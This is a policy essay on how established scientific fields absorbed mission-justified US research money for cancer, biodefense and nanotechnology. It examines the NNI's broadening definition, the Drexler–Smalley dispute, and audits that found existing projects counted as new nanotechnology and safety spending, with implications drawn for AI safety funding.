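# How existing disciplines absorbed research money meant for nanotechnology, biodefense and cancer, and what that suggests for AI safety funding

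## What mission-justified research money is and how capture is recognised

Mission-justified funding is research money that a legislature grants because of a stated public goal, such as curing cancer or defending a population against biological weapons. Legislators and voters can judge the research against that goal, which they cannot do with general support for physics or biology. Capture occurs when established fields receive mission-justified money but barely redirect their work towards the stated goal. It can happen without bad faith or rule-breaking when an agency is in a hurry to start, a university has laboratories to fill and a scientist has a half-finished project. Governments have begun to fund research on AI safety, which is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and three older American programmes give some idea of where that money might go.

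The National Cancer Act of 1971 put the War on Cancer into law. Campaigners led by the health lobbyist Mary Lasker had promised a cure. The responsible agency was the National Cancer Institute, one of the specialised institutes within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Congress made a record $1.59 billion available over three years, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, spending barely kept up with inflation during the 1970s.

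President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000. Its stated aim is to understand and control matter at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre, and so revolutionise technology and industry. "Nanotechnology" had first become popular as a name for molecular manufacturing, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build products with machines that position individual molecules. A White House council coordinates the participating agencies, which together received about $20.9 billion for the NNI from fiscal year 2001 to 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. A small part of that money goes to research on the environmental, health and safety (EHS) risks of nanotechnology.

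The biodefense programme followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters of that autumn. Its goal was to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests (medical countermeasures) against germs and toxins that a terrorist might release. The money went to another NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a reply to a protest signed by more than 750 microbiologists, puts the amount at about $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2003 and slightly more in the years after.

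### The terms

Some kinds of capture happen in an agency's accounts and others in the laboratory. Reclassification happens in the accounts, when an agency counts projects it already funds as part of the new programme without adding any money. A family does the same when it announces a fitness budget and includes the gym membership it has paid for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* describes something close to this in federal climate policy, a "packaging of mostly existing programs" into a strategy.

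In substitution, new money pays for existing work, which frees the old budget for other uses. For example, a student whose grandmother sends him money for textbooks he was going to buy anyway can spend his own on concert tickets. Substitution can be done openly, and NIAID described it as a benefit. Biodefense money paid for studies of anthrax and plague that general microbiology funds had supported, so the institute could fund more grants on other microbes.

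Relabelling is when an applicant, either a scientist or a university, describes existing work in the mission's words without changing it much. Redirection is the opposite, in which scientists change what they study because of the money. Which of the two a scientist chooses depends heavily on her switching cost, meaning what she loses or must be paid to move to a different research topic. What she loses includes years of specialised training, equipment and a reputation among people who know her work.

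Goal displacement occurs when a different or easier aim replaces the mission that justified a programme. For example, a man might take up walking to lose weight and end up caring only about his step count.

### From the promise to the award

Mission money begins with a promise by a president, a lobby or both. Congress then passes an appropriation, which allows an agency to spend up to a given sum. The agency incurs an obligation when it commits to paying someone, and the payment itself is an outlay. The Congressional Research Service's *Crosscut Budgets in Ecosystem Restoration Initiatives* compares the appropriation to a credit card limit, the obligation to signing the receipt, and the outlay to paying the bill. The three can fall in different years, so a table of appropriations and a table of outlays may give quite different pictures of the same programme.

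The appropriation goes to an agency that already has staff, grantees and unfinished projects. Congress makes separate appropriations to 24 of NIH's 27 institutes and centres, and in recent decades it has mostly accepted the priorities that NIH sets with advice from scientists and the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)* (2025). The NNI has no fund of its own. Each participating agency draws up its own nanotechnology budget, and the official total is the sum of these budgets. Substitution becomes possible at this step because an agency with both a mission budget and an ordinary budget could pay for the same project from either.

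Next the agency decides what the mission covers. The NNI's definition of nanotechnology covers work on matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, a range of sizes rather than a purpose, and federal agencies had funded research at that scale for more than a decade before the initiative. NIAID asked panels of researchers from universities, industry and government to draw up its biodefense agenda, and the resulting priority list included more than 50 germs. Definitions have to be written by people who understand the science, and they mostly come from the established fields. Reclassification happens at this stage, because a broad definition lets an agency count much of its existing work towards the mission. Goal displacement is also easiest here, because a new definition can change the aim without a vote.

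The agency then invites proposals. It can reserve money for a narrow topic or let applicants choose their own, and NIAID did both. Either way, a scientist who reads the invitation must decide whether to change her work (redirection) or her description of it (relabelling).

Peer review comes next. At NIH, a panel of outside scientists called a study section scores the applications. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the procedure. At least three members write critiques of an application and give it preliminary scores from 1 to 9. The panel generally discusses only the better half of the applications. Every member then scores each application discussed, and the average becomes its final score. An advisory council then weighs merit and the agency's priorities, and the institute's director makes the decision.

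The panel judges scientific and technical merit, and its members come from the field they are reviewing. Microbiologists can tell good microbiology from bad, but a high score from them does not show that a project brings a smallpox vaccine any closer. The mission is considered mainly at the second stage. In 2005 NIH's central review office had no study sections for biodefense and ranked biodefense applications together with all the others, while NIAID's own panels reviewed the responses to its reserved calls. NIH has since moved all peer review into the central office, according to its *Notice to Applicants of Adjustments to Achieve Consistency in Peer Review*.

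NIH is changing how much the score counts. Until November 2025, about half of the institutes relied mainly on paylines, which are cut-offs in the ranking, to decide what to fund. NIH has told them to move away from paylines and consider scores in the context of its priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). In August 2026, NIH proposed to stop releasing the final scores. Officials who are less bound by the score have more freedom to insist on the mission, but also to decide what it is.

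Finally, the institute makes the award, charges it to an account and reports it under one or more headings. If an old project has moved to the mission account, substitution is now complete.

### An accounting identity

The terms fit together in a simple sum:

reported increase = reclassified + substituted + new work

new work = work on the mission + work only near it

Suppose a programme reports a funding increase of 100. Of this, 30 is reclassified money for projects that the agency was already funding but has only now begun to count. Another 20 is substituted money, which pays for existing projects that a different budget used to cover. The remaining 50 pays for new work, with 30 going to the mission itself and 20 to related topics. The reported increase is therefore more than three times the amount that went to new research on the mission.

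The same numbers can be read more favourably. Congress added only 70, since the reclassified 30 was already in the budget. If the agency spends the 20 it has freed on other research, science as a whole has gained the full 70. A critic who says the mission got 30 out of 100 and an official who says no field lost money can both be right, and much of the dispute over biodefense is of this kind.

The sum has no separate terms for relabelling and redirection, because they describe how a project ended up in its category. A relabelled project counts as substituted if an older grant used to pay for it, and usually as near the mission if the money bought more of the same work. A redirected scientist adds to the work on the mission, but her old topic loses her work. Goal displacement moves the boundary between "on" and "near". If the agency widens its goal to include the 20 counted as near, the work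 counted as on the mission rises from 30 to 50, even though no laboratory has changed what it does.

Research has additionality if it exists only because the mission money was spent. Capture means that little of the research towards the stated goal is additional. A relabelled project may still be excellent, and it may have spillovers, which are benefits for a goal other than the one it was funded to serve. NIAID pointed out that biodefense grants supported work on signalling pathways and secretion systems common to many bacteria, whether or not anyone would use those bacteria as weapons. That is a reason to value the work, but it does not show how much closer the country came to the countermeasures it was paying for.

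Additionality is hard to establish because nobody can observe the budget Congress would have passed without the promise. NIAID maintained that NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003. That is plausible, because the administration had already decided to give the money to some agency, but it concerns only the size of the budget. There are five main kinds of evidence about what each laboratory would have done without the mission, and none is sufficient alone.

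### What the evidence can reveal

Budget tables are the easiest evidence of capture to obtain and the least reliable. Most are budget crosscuts, which add up spending on one theme across many agencies, using figures each agency reports for itself. A sudden rise in a crosscut, or the first appearance of an agency, is rarely more than a hint of reclassification, because the table does not record whether the projects are new. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, met this problem when it examined reports of climate spending from 1993 to 2004. GAO's *Climate Change* (2005) found that the White House budget office had added accounts without explaining whether they were new programmes or old ones counted for the first time. The Defense Department, for example, was listed with $83 million in 2003 after appearing in no earlier report. The detailed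 figures for climate science were no better, because the coordinating programme had sorted them by seven different methods in those twelve years.

The categories in NIH's own tables also cannot be added together. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* states that the agency does not budget by disease and may count one project at its full cost under several headings. A change in method can look like a change in spending. NIH (2026) warned that some of its figures for 2025 differ from earlier ones only because it had changed how it counts. It did recalculate the two previous years for every category that the new method had shifted by 2 percent or more, which is close to what GAO had asked of the climate reports two decades earlier.

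Project audits are better evidence of reclassification, and they can catch relabelling too. For *Nanotechnology* (2008), GAO auditors read abstracts and grant applications for 119 projects that five agencies had reported as EHS research. They judged each project's main purpose, asked agency officials about doubtful cases, and concluded that 22 projects were not primarily about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of the 22 aimed to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, and officials said they had found no better category for them. When GAO looked at projects from 2010, the purpose of 18 percent was still unclear. GAO tested projects against the government's own definition of EHS research, so its audits could not show whether that definition had drifted from the original goal. To find goal displacement, an auditor would have to compare the projects with what Congress was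 promised at the start. A correct label also does not prove that a project is new.

Detecting substitution requires grant counts from before and after the money arrived. If mission money took over old projects, they should move from one category to the other, and the freed budget should appear as extra grants somewhere. But the result depends on what is counted. The microbiologists who protested in 2005 had counted grants from four study sections. NIAID replied that by 2004 thirty study sections were reviewing grants in bacterial physiology, and that the second period in the comparison was eight months shorter than the first. Counting grants can also give a different result from counting money. By NIAID's figures, the number of its grants outside biodefense fell after 2003 while total spending on them rose, because each grant cost more.

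Publication records can separate relabelling from redirection, at least in principle. If a scientist's papers after the award concern the same organism and use the same methods as before, and only the introductions have changed, she has relabelled. But papers appear years after the money, and anyone who wants to cover thousands of scientists has to search for words, which relabelling changes. It changes the words in grant abstracts too. NIAID's advice to applicants explained that NIH's sorting software looks for keywords and gives most weight to those in the title, and that a sentence such as "This project will not study lung cancer" would put a project under lung cancer. The wording could also affect which study section reviewed the application.

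The remaining method is to interview scientists. Only the scientist can say what she would have worked on without the award, so a frank interview comes closer to measuring additionality than any table. But she has an incentive to tell a funder that the money changed her research and to tell her colleagues that it did not, and after ten years she may not remember which was true. Unsuccessful applicants and people who left the field could tell us the most about what the money displaced, but they are hard to find.

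## How nanotechnology's founding goal was replaced by a broader definition

Nanotechnology is a good case for studying goal displacement because Eric Drexler set out his goal in a popular book in 1986, fourteen years before the US government started a programme under the same name. By 2000, most scientists who used the word "nanotechnology" meant something much broader.

### From molecular machines to a range of sizes

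Histories of nanotechnology usually begin in December 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman gave an after-dinner talk to the American Physical Society called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He said that, as far as he could see, the laws of physics allowed people to move matter around atom by atom. He also offered $1,000 for an electric motor no bigger than 1/64 of an inch on any side, and the same for shrinking a page of text to 1/25,000 of its size. Few scientists followed up the suggestion. Feynman did not use the word "nanotechnology", which the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi introduced in 1974 for very precise machining of surfaces. The physicist Richard Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, points out that Feynman's talk became a founding event only in retrospect.

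As a student at MIT in 1977, Drexler began to think about molecular machines that could build other molecular machines. He came across Feynman's talk two years later, and his first article on the subject, in 1981, presented the talk as the origin of the idea. His 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, brought the idea to the public. The book centers on the assembler, a molecule-sized machine that could place atoms in almost any arrangement the laws of nature allow. Making a useful product would take millions of assemblers, so they would first have to copy themselves. *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) retells the book's claims that a vat of assemblers could grow a rocket engine in less than a day with almost no human attention, and that assemblers copying themselves out of control could reduce all life on Earth to "gray goo".

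A rival meaning appeared in October 1987, when Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology projects and defined the subject as manufacture and measurement in the range from 0.1 to 100 nanometres, with no mention of machines. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) follows the competition between the two meanings in the United States up to 2005. It draws on 16 interviews, 12 congressional hearings, hundreds of news stories and 52 issues of the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded to spread his ideas. The institute was already complaining in its newsletter about the "broader, British meaning" in 1990.

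For most of the 1990s the press used "nanotechnology" in Drexler's sense, often in reviews of science fiction, while more and more physicists and chemists used it for research on anything smaller than a micron (a thousand nanometres). Some of these scientists mixed with Drexler's followers. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, said that Drexler's ideas had drawn him into the field, and he spoke at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997. He continued to describe nanotechnology as a revolution but rejected Drexler's idea of self-replicating machines.

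Physical scientists also had a financial reason to adopt the word. NIH was on course to double its budget in five years, while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology initiative was one way to get Congress excited about those fields. President Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000 in a speech at the California Institute of Technology, where he repeated Feynman's question about what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. The initiative's official definition, however, was closer to the British one. It gave a range of sizes and added only that unique phenomena at that scale make new applications possible.

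### What each definition covers

A molecule of table sugar is about a nanometre long, most proteins measure a few nanometres and a poliovirus about 30. Much of what chemists make falls within the official range or is built from parts that do. The grains and coatings that materials scientists control to make metals stronger or surfaces more slippery also fall within it. The smallest parts of transistors were close to 100 nanometres when the initiative began, and chipmakers were making them smaller. A chemist who already made catalyst particles five nanometres wide could become a nanotechnologist without changing their experiments.

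Jones lists the fields that came together under the name nanotechnology, including precision engineering, semiconductor physics, surface science, the attempt to make circuits from single molecules, and the study of powders and colloids (fine particles suspended in a liquid). All of them existed before nanotechnology became a policy, and largely kept their own leaders and histories afterwards. Some already had products. Manufacturers of titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, had learned to control its particle size well enough to use it in sunscreen, which nanotechnology's supporters could now present as an early success. Schummer and Baird remarked in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (2004) that about fifteen years earlier people would have associated making new materials at this scale with synthetic chemistry or materials science.

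The phrase about unique phenomena was meant to exclude some of this, since it requires a material to have a property at the nanoscale that it lacks in bulk. Quantum dots, which are specks of semiconductor whose colour depends on their size, easily qualify. But many materials change in some way when their particles become small enough, so an agency that wants to count a project can usually find a property to cite. Keiper reports that an official from the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, told Congress that photography was a relatively old branch of nanotechnology.

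Defining nanotechnology as molecular manufacturing would have excluded nearly all of this research. A project would have qualified only if it brought science closer to machines that position molecules and join them into a product according to a design. No laboratory could build products this way in 2000. The best-known step in that direction was in 1989, when IBM physicists spelled out the company's name by moving 35 xenon atoms one at a time, but the atoms only rested on a surface and did not join together. Drexler had published a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992, and a small circle of engineers was designing molecular machines on paper. An agency bound by this definition would have had very few experienced applicants for the initiative's first budget of $422 million.

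That is a respectable reason to choose the broader definition. It also covers research on assemblers, because an assembler would be only nanometres across. But the founding goal went from being all of nanotechnology to one eligible topic among thousands, and it had to compete with fields that had their own laboratories, publications and reviewers.

### How recruiting support displaced the goal

Organisational researchers Grodal and O'Mahony (2017) studied how this happened in *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?* They treat molecular manufacturing as a grand challenge, which they define as a complex problem that matters to the whole of society and has no clear solution. Most earlier studies focused on how people come to agree on such a goal. In a passage quoted by Hudson (2018), in *Field mobilization and how little we know… #PhD*, Grodal and O'Mahony complain that nobody had explained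 "what happens after mobilization", when a mixed group of supporters has to act.

They combined several methods to follow five communities in nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005: futurists, government officials, scientists, entrepreneurs, and service providers who sold their help to the other groups. They then built a model from what they observed instead of testing a theory chosen beforehand. Their main finding, which they call a duality of mobilisation, is that the strategies that persuaded such different groups to support molecular manufacturing also helped to replace it with less ambitious goals.

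The history of the word suggests how the same strategy can win support for a field and displace its original goal. A promise to transform manufacturing, medicine and computing gives many groups a reason to join, and a loose definition allows them in. Each group has its own projects and deadlines. Officials have to report results before the next budget, entrepreneurs need products, and scientists need papers. They can all deliver something at the nanoscale on that schedule, but not an assembler. If the advocates had insisted on assemblers from the beginning, they would have kept the goal but lost most of their allies. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, although one pioneering physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers seeking the initiative had hyped nanotechnology "way beyond Drexler".

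The model is limited because it comes from a single field. Drexler's goal of molecular manufacturing also had almost no funding to lose before 2000, so the communities were not choosing between two funded programmes. His supporters had set up an Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in 1991, which gave small grants. The study explains how the goal lost its place in the field better than it shows how much money the goal would have received under a narrower definition.

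Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, studied the same five communities and found that the groups that first broadened the definition of nanotechnology later tried to narrow it. The paper distinguishes the field's social boundary, which determines who belongs to it, from its symbolic boundary, which determines what counts as nanotechnology. Futurists and government officials formed the core because they identified most strongly with nanotechnology, and at first they widened both boundaries to attract money and attention. The money drew in scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, some of whom stretched the definition further to make the field bigger. Eventually the newcomers threatened the core groups' identity and access to the money they had helped raise, so the core groups tried to narrow the definition and use it to keep newcomers out.

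Scientists were on the edge of nanotechnology in the sense that they depended on it less than futurists did. A chemist who called her work nanotechnology could go back to calling it chemistry if the money ran out, so she had little reason to care whether the definition stayed coherent. A futurist at the Foresight Institute had no older discipline to return to.

The futurists tried more than once to narrow the meaning of "nanotechnology". In 1993 Drexler used the Foresight newsletter to define it as thorough control of matter at the molecular level, including molecular manufacturing. Ten years later he told a reporter that the term was almost meaningless if it covered waterproof coatings for fabric. Scientists could safely ignore the futurists' definition, since the futurists awarded few grants, but they could not ignore the government's.

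Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, accused the scientists and officials of taking over the word "nanotechnology" in two steps. First, a vastly broader definition let specialists from many fields associate unrelated research with the glamour of Feynman's vision. Then the leaders of the resulting "funding coalition" tried to narrow the definition to exclude the vision itself. He thought they misunderstood its technical basis, distrusted its promise, and feared that public alarm about self-replicating machines would endanger their grants.

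Drexler was not a neutral witness, but the independent studies support much of his chronology. Granqvist and Laurila document the broadening in detail, and they found that futurists stopped appearing at congressional hearings on nanotechnology after 2003. None of this shows that everyone in the supposed coalition shared a plan. Many scientists may have joined for the money without knowing or caring what Drexler had proposed. By 2005 even the Foresight Institute had stopped emphasising self-replicating machines. It adopted a mission broad enough to cover products such as sunscreen, which was to ensure the "beneficial implementation of nanotechnology".

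### The study that Congress ordered

Drexler's supporters have a more specific complaint about the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which gave the initiative a basis in law. They say Congress was about to order a study of molecular manufacturing when someone changed it into a study of something else. The bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2003 did call for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and what stood in its way. The act that President Bush signed in December called instead for a study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly".

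In molecular manufacturing, a machine would put each molecule in place, whereas in self-assembly the molecules arrange themselves because of their shapes and the forces between them, as soap molecules do when they form a bubble. Chemists had used self-assembly in the laboratory for years, and nobody doubted that it could make simple structures. The new wording therefore replaced a question that divided the experts with one they could already partly answer.

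Some of Drexler's supporters blamed lobbying by the nanotechnology industry, which is possible, but the change in the text does not show who asked for it or why. A congressional aide could simply have thought the new phrase was more scientific. In the same act, Congress still ordered a study of whether the country needed standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, even though it had dropped the question of whether anyone could build them. That provision does not fit well with a plan to erase Drexler's ideas. The act's definition of nanotechnology gave no size range. It covered work at the atomic and molecular level that aimed at fundamentally new properties and functions, which is at least as broad as the official definition.

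### The case for leaving molecular manufacturing out

Many scientists thought the initiative had simply declined to fund something that would not work. In written testimony to Congress in 1999, before the initiative existed, Smalley called Drexler's version of nanotechnology "just a dream" and said that simple facts of nature would prevent it from ever becoming real.

In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley described two obstacles to a machine that builds molecules atom by atom. When two molecules react, the atoms around the new bond also move and affect the outcome. To control the reaction fully, the machine would have to hold many atoms at once, in a space about a nanometre across. Its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so there would be no room for enough of them. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. He called the second obstacle the sticky fingers problem, because an atom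 might bond to a finger and not come off at the right place.

Drexler replied that his assemblers did not need such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, join molecules very precisely by holding them in a suitable position, without controlling every atom. Ribosomes, which build proteins, even follow instructions. Drexler argued that if such machines were impossible, life would be too. The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or a silicon chip. If Drexler's machines worked without water, Smalley said, Drexler would have to explain what chemistry they used. Drexler answered that he had always proposed a mechanical system that worked outside water, and referred Smalley to the calculations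 in *Nanosystems*.

Keiper found Drexler's reply devastating and wrote that no scientist had produced a solid argument that molecular manufacturing was impossible. He may well be right, since the existence of ribosomes rules out the broadest version of Smalley's objection. But ribosomes make proteins from a small set of similar building blocks, which doesn't show that a machine could assemble a rocket engine. Keiper also acknowledged that nobody knew how to make an assembler. A funding agency can reject a proposal without proof that its goal is impossible, and it can reasonably ask what work the applicant would do first.

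George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, made roughly this point when he described assemblers as "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle". The science writer Philip Ball quoted him in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, and added that assemblers lay far beyond the abilities of the time and that no one was seriously trying to make them. The lack of serious attempts is weaker evidence against assemblers than it sounds, because scientists seldom attempt work that has no funding.

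Jones raised a different objection in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). He accepted that molecular machines exist, since every cell is full of them, but argued that Drexler had chosen the wrong design. At that scale, heat constantly jostles the parts and surfaces stick together. Rigid gears and bearings would have to overcome these effects, whereas cells use them, with proteins that fold and flex as they are knocked about. On this view, molecular machinery was a reasonable long-term goal, but the research that would achieve it looked much more like the biology and polymer physics that governments were already funding.

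Jones also rejected the claim that established scientists had stolen a programme. His blog post *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative* describes the story popular with Drexler's followers, in which Drexler's vision inspired the government to launch the initiative and chemists and materials scientists then hijacked it. In 2011 he wrote that science is far less uniform than this story implies. The fields involved had argued among themselves over who owned nanotechnology, and politicians and businesses had done as much as scientists to create the project. He accepted that the money gave existing fields a clear incentive to adopt the new name, and he called the result relabelling.

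The promises made to the public partly support his side. In his State of the Union address in January 2000, Clinton spoke of materials ten times stronger than steel and molecular computers the size of a teardrop. Materials scientists and physicists could honestly claim to be working towards both. If the initiative's goal was what the president told Congress, its managers did not abandon it by refusing to fund assemblers. Goal displacement is much clearer in the history of the field, where molecular manufacturing was the original goal, than in the history of the appropriation.

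The Foresight Institute traces Smalley's attack to an April 2000 article in *Wired*, in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that self-replicating machines could destroy life on Earth. It says Smalley feared for the government's funding and tried to calm people down by dismissing the machines as impossible. But he had told Congress much the same thing a year earlier, which counts against this as an explanation of his beliefs. Fear for the funding could still explain why he repeated the argument so publicly in 2001.

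The scientific case against assemblers explains why reviewers would have turned down a proposal to build one, but not why the initiative's launch brochure was titled *Shaping the World Atom by Atom*. Several of the initiative's supporters used the excitement of Drexler's vision to win the money, then cited the vision's technical weakness when he asked for a share. Someone can sincerely hold both positions, but a legislator who heard only the first would have had a poor idea of what research the money would fund.

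### The 2006 review and the money since

The National Research Council, which advises the government on behalf of the national academies, carried out the study that Congress had ordered and published the results in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*, its review of the whole initiative. The committee concluded that self-assembly was feasible for simple materials and devices but unlikely to be enough for complicated ones, since errors become more likely as the number of parts grows. It also went beyond the act's narrow wording to consider Drexler's proposal, which it called site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing.

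The committee found that theorists could calculate how molecular manufacturing systems might perform, but that nobody could reliably predict which chemical reactions the systems could carry out, how fast they would run, how many errors they would make or how much energy they would waste. It also found that nobody could say which line of research was most likely to lead to such systems. The committee did not declare molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations that were linked to the abstract models and could guide the long-term vision.

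This was less than Drexler wanted, because the committee declined to treat his calculations as a plan. It also differed greatly from Smalley's claim that the facts of nature had settled the matter. When nobody can predict whether a technology will work, an agency has good reasons to refuse a large programme but fairly weak reasons to refuse a few cheap experiments. The initiative could have afforded them, since federal spending on nanotechnology was almost a billion dollars in 2004 alone, according to the historian W. Patrick McCray.

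The agencies do not appear to have taken the advice, at least at first. The New Atlantis, which had published Keiper's article, later reported that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the exploratory experiments that the Research Council had called for. Whether that is strictly true depends on the disputed definition of nanotechnology. Federal agencies did support chemists who made moving molecules and built structures out of DNA, and Drexler regarded some of that work as a possible route to his goal. Fraser Stoddart, who had spoken alongside Smalley at Foresight's 1995 conference, shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines. His field had developed them through synthetic chemistry, without a molecular manufacturing programme.

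In 2008 a British research council funded one of the first direct experiments on Drexler's ideas. It gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about £1.7 million over five years to test whether the tip of a scanning microscope could build structures by pressing atoms into place, as two of Drexler's allies had proposed for diamond. Moriarty had publicly criticised Drexler's ideas but still thought they deserved a test. In 2011 his group reported that it could flip pairs of silicon atoms on a surface by mechanical force alone.

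From the late 2010s, the US Department of Energy's Advanced Manufacturing Office funded several similar projects under the name "atomically precise manufacturing". In one, Zyvex, a Texas company with ties to the Foresight Institute, worked with academic partners to improve microscopes that remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. The sums were tiny compared with the initiative's annual budget. Neither the British nor the American researchers tried to make a machine that copies itself, and nobody has yet built an assembler.

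## How existing projects were counted as new nanotechnology and safety spending

The broad definition of nanotechnology affected how the government counted its spending as well as which research it funded. The NNI's official budget adds up spending across agencies, so its size depends on which projects they decide to count. According to officials who helped run the initiative, some of its early growth came from spending that agencies had already planned or begun under other headings. Auditors later found a similar problem in the figures for safety research.

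### How agencies build the total

Every year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, gives agencies a definition of nanotechnology and asks what they spend on it. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), an early outside review of the initiative, quotes the definition in use at the time. The definition covered both research at the nanoscale and building nanoscale structures into larger materials and systems, so an agency could count research on a large device if scientists controlled some of its parts at the nanoscale.

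Each agency searches its own projects for ones that fit and reports a total. NIH, for example, finds its safety projects with a computerised keyword search. OMB collects the totals, and the White House council that coordinates the initiative publishes them in a supplement to the president's budget. GAO found that OMB's analysts checked whether the totals were consistent but did not look at individual projects. Officials did tell agencies not to report the same dollar twice.

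An agency can count a project without changing it. The initiative's plan let each agency choose projects that served its own mission. The initiative's managers could suggest priorities but had no authority to tell an agency what to study.

Suppose a university announces a water initiative and asks its departments what they already spend on water. The chemists report their work on filters, the engineers report a study of dams, and the historians report a book about canals. The total comes to $5 million before the university has spent anything new. The departments have answered honestly, and their list is useful to anyone looking for colleagues who know about water. But the total misleads donors if the university's president presents it as the initiative's budget.

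The NNI's crosscut had a similar legitimate use. Agencies needed a list of all the work under way, new or old, so that they could share the cost of expensive equipment and avoid funding the same research twice.

### Correcting the early budgets

The National Research Council's review gives the following figures, in millions of dollars. The 2002 figures are estimates, and the 2003 figures are the president's requests.

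| Agency | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 85 | 97 | 150 | 199 | 221 |
| Defense Department | 70 | 70 | 123 | 180 | 201 |
| Energy Department | 58 | 58 | 88 | 91 | 139 |
| NIH | 21 | 32 | 40 | 41 | 43 |
| NASA | 5 | 5 | 22 | 46 | 51 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 16 | 8 | 33 | 38 | 44 |
| Others | – | – | 8 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
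| Total | 255 | 270 | 464 | 604.9 | 709.9 |

The figures for 1999 and 2000 are from before the initiative. When it began, agencies were already spending $270 million a year on nanoscale research, equal to 58 percent of the $464 million they reported for its first year. In that sense, most of the first budget was not new. Nobody hid this, and the yearly figures show it, but it is easier to miss in a cumulative total. If agencies had kept spending $270 million a year without the initiative, they would have spent about $4 billion of the NNI's $20.9 billion total for 2001 to 2015 anyway.

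The table cannot show how much of each later increase was new. Some members of the interagency committee that coordinates the initiative told the National Research Council that 25 to 30 percent of the increase in 2002 came from "reclassification or reallocation" of research money that agencies already had. The correction is simple:

reported increase = 604.9 − 464 = about $141 million, or 30 percent

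existing money = 25 to 30 percent of the increase = about $35 million to $42 million

new money = about $99 million to $106 million, or 21 to 23 percent

Even this growth figure may be slightly too high. If agencies were already spending the $35 million to $42 million on the same projects in 2001, the 2001 total should include that money too. This would raise the 2001 total to about $500 million and lower the growth to roughly 20 percent.

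The estimate comes from unnamed officials who did not list the projects behind it. It is believable mainly because it made their own programme look smaller. It also combines reclassification with reallocation, in which an agency moves money from one programme to another. Reallocated money can pay for new nanotechnology research. If the officials were right, $35 million to $42 million is therefore the maximum for reclassification in 2002.

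They did not say which agencies were responsible. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the Defense Department and NASA accounted for $130 million of the increase, so most of the existing money was probably theirs.

The figure for 2001 had also changed. The review describes the president's $485 million request for 2002 as almost 15 percent more than the year before. That is true only if the 2001 budget was about $422 million, the figure with which the initiative began. Compared with the $464 million in the table, the request was less than 5 percent higher. Agencies may have spent more in 2001 than they had planned or counted more projects, but the review does not explain the difference.

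For 2003, the officials said that only the NSF and NIH increases included new funding. Those two increases came to $24 million of the $105 million increase planned for the whole initiative. At most 23 percent of the planned increase was therefore new money, which would have raised the initiative's total by no more than 4 percent, compared with the reported 17 percent.

The largest increase in 2003 was at the Energy Department, which planned to raise its nanotechnology spending by more than half, from $91 million to $139 million, without any new funding. The increase may have been real. The initiative planned to spend more that year on research centres and instruments, and an agency with a flat budget can pay for a new laboratory by closing an old programme in another field. But the department could also have produced the same figure by counting more of its existing work as nanotechnology,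 and a reader of the crosscut cannot tell which it did.

### The audit of safety research

The most thorough check of the crosscut covered only a small part of it, the money for environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. Nanoparticles can enter cells, and some may cross from the blood into the brain, so environmental groups and parts of industry wanted to know how much the government was spending to study the risks. Agencies began to report this research separately in fiscal year 2005. For 2006 they reported $37.7 million, or 3 percent of the $1.3 billion they spent on nanotechnology.

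GAO's 2008 audit covered the five agencies that had provided 96 percent of the $37.7 million. To meet the official definition, a project's "primary purpose" had to be understanding and addressing the risks of nanotechnology to health and the environment. Of the 119 projects, 22 did not meet it. They had received $6.5 million, or 18 percent of the reported money, which the audit's summary rounds to about 20 percent.

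NSF had funded 20 of the 22 projects, and those 20 made up 30 percent of the money it had reported as risk research. The other two belonged to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards. The auditors accepted every project from the Environmental Protection Agency, NIH and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

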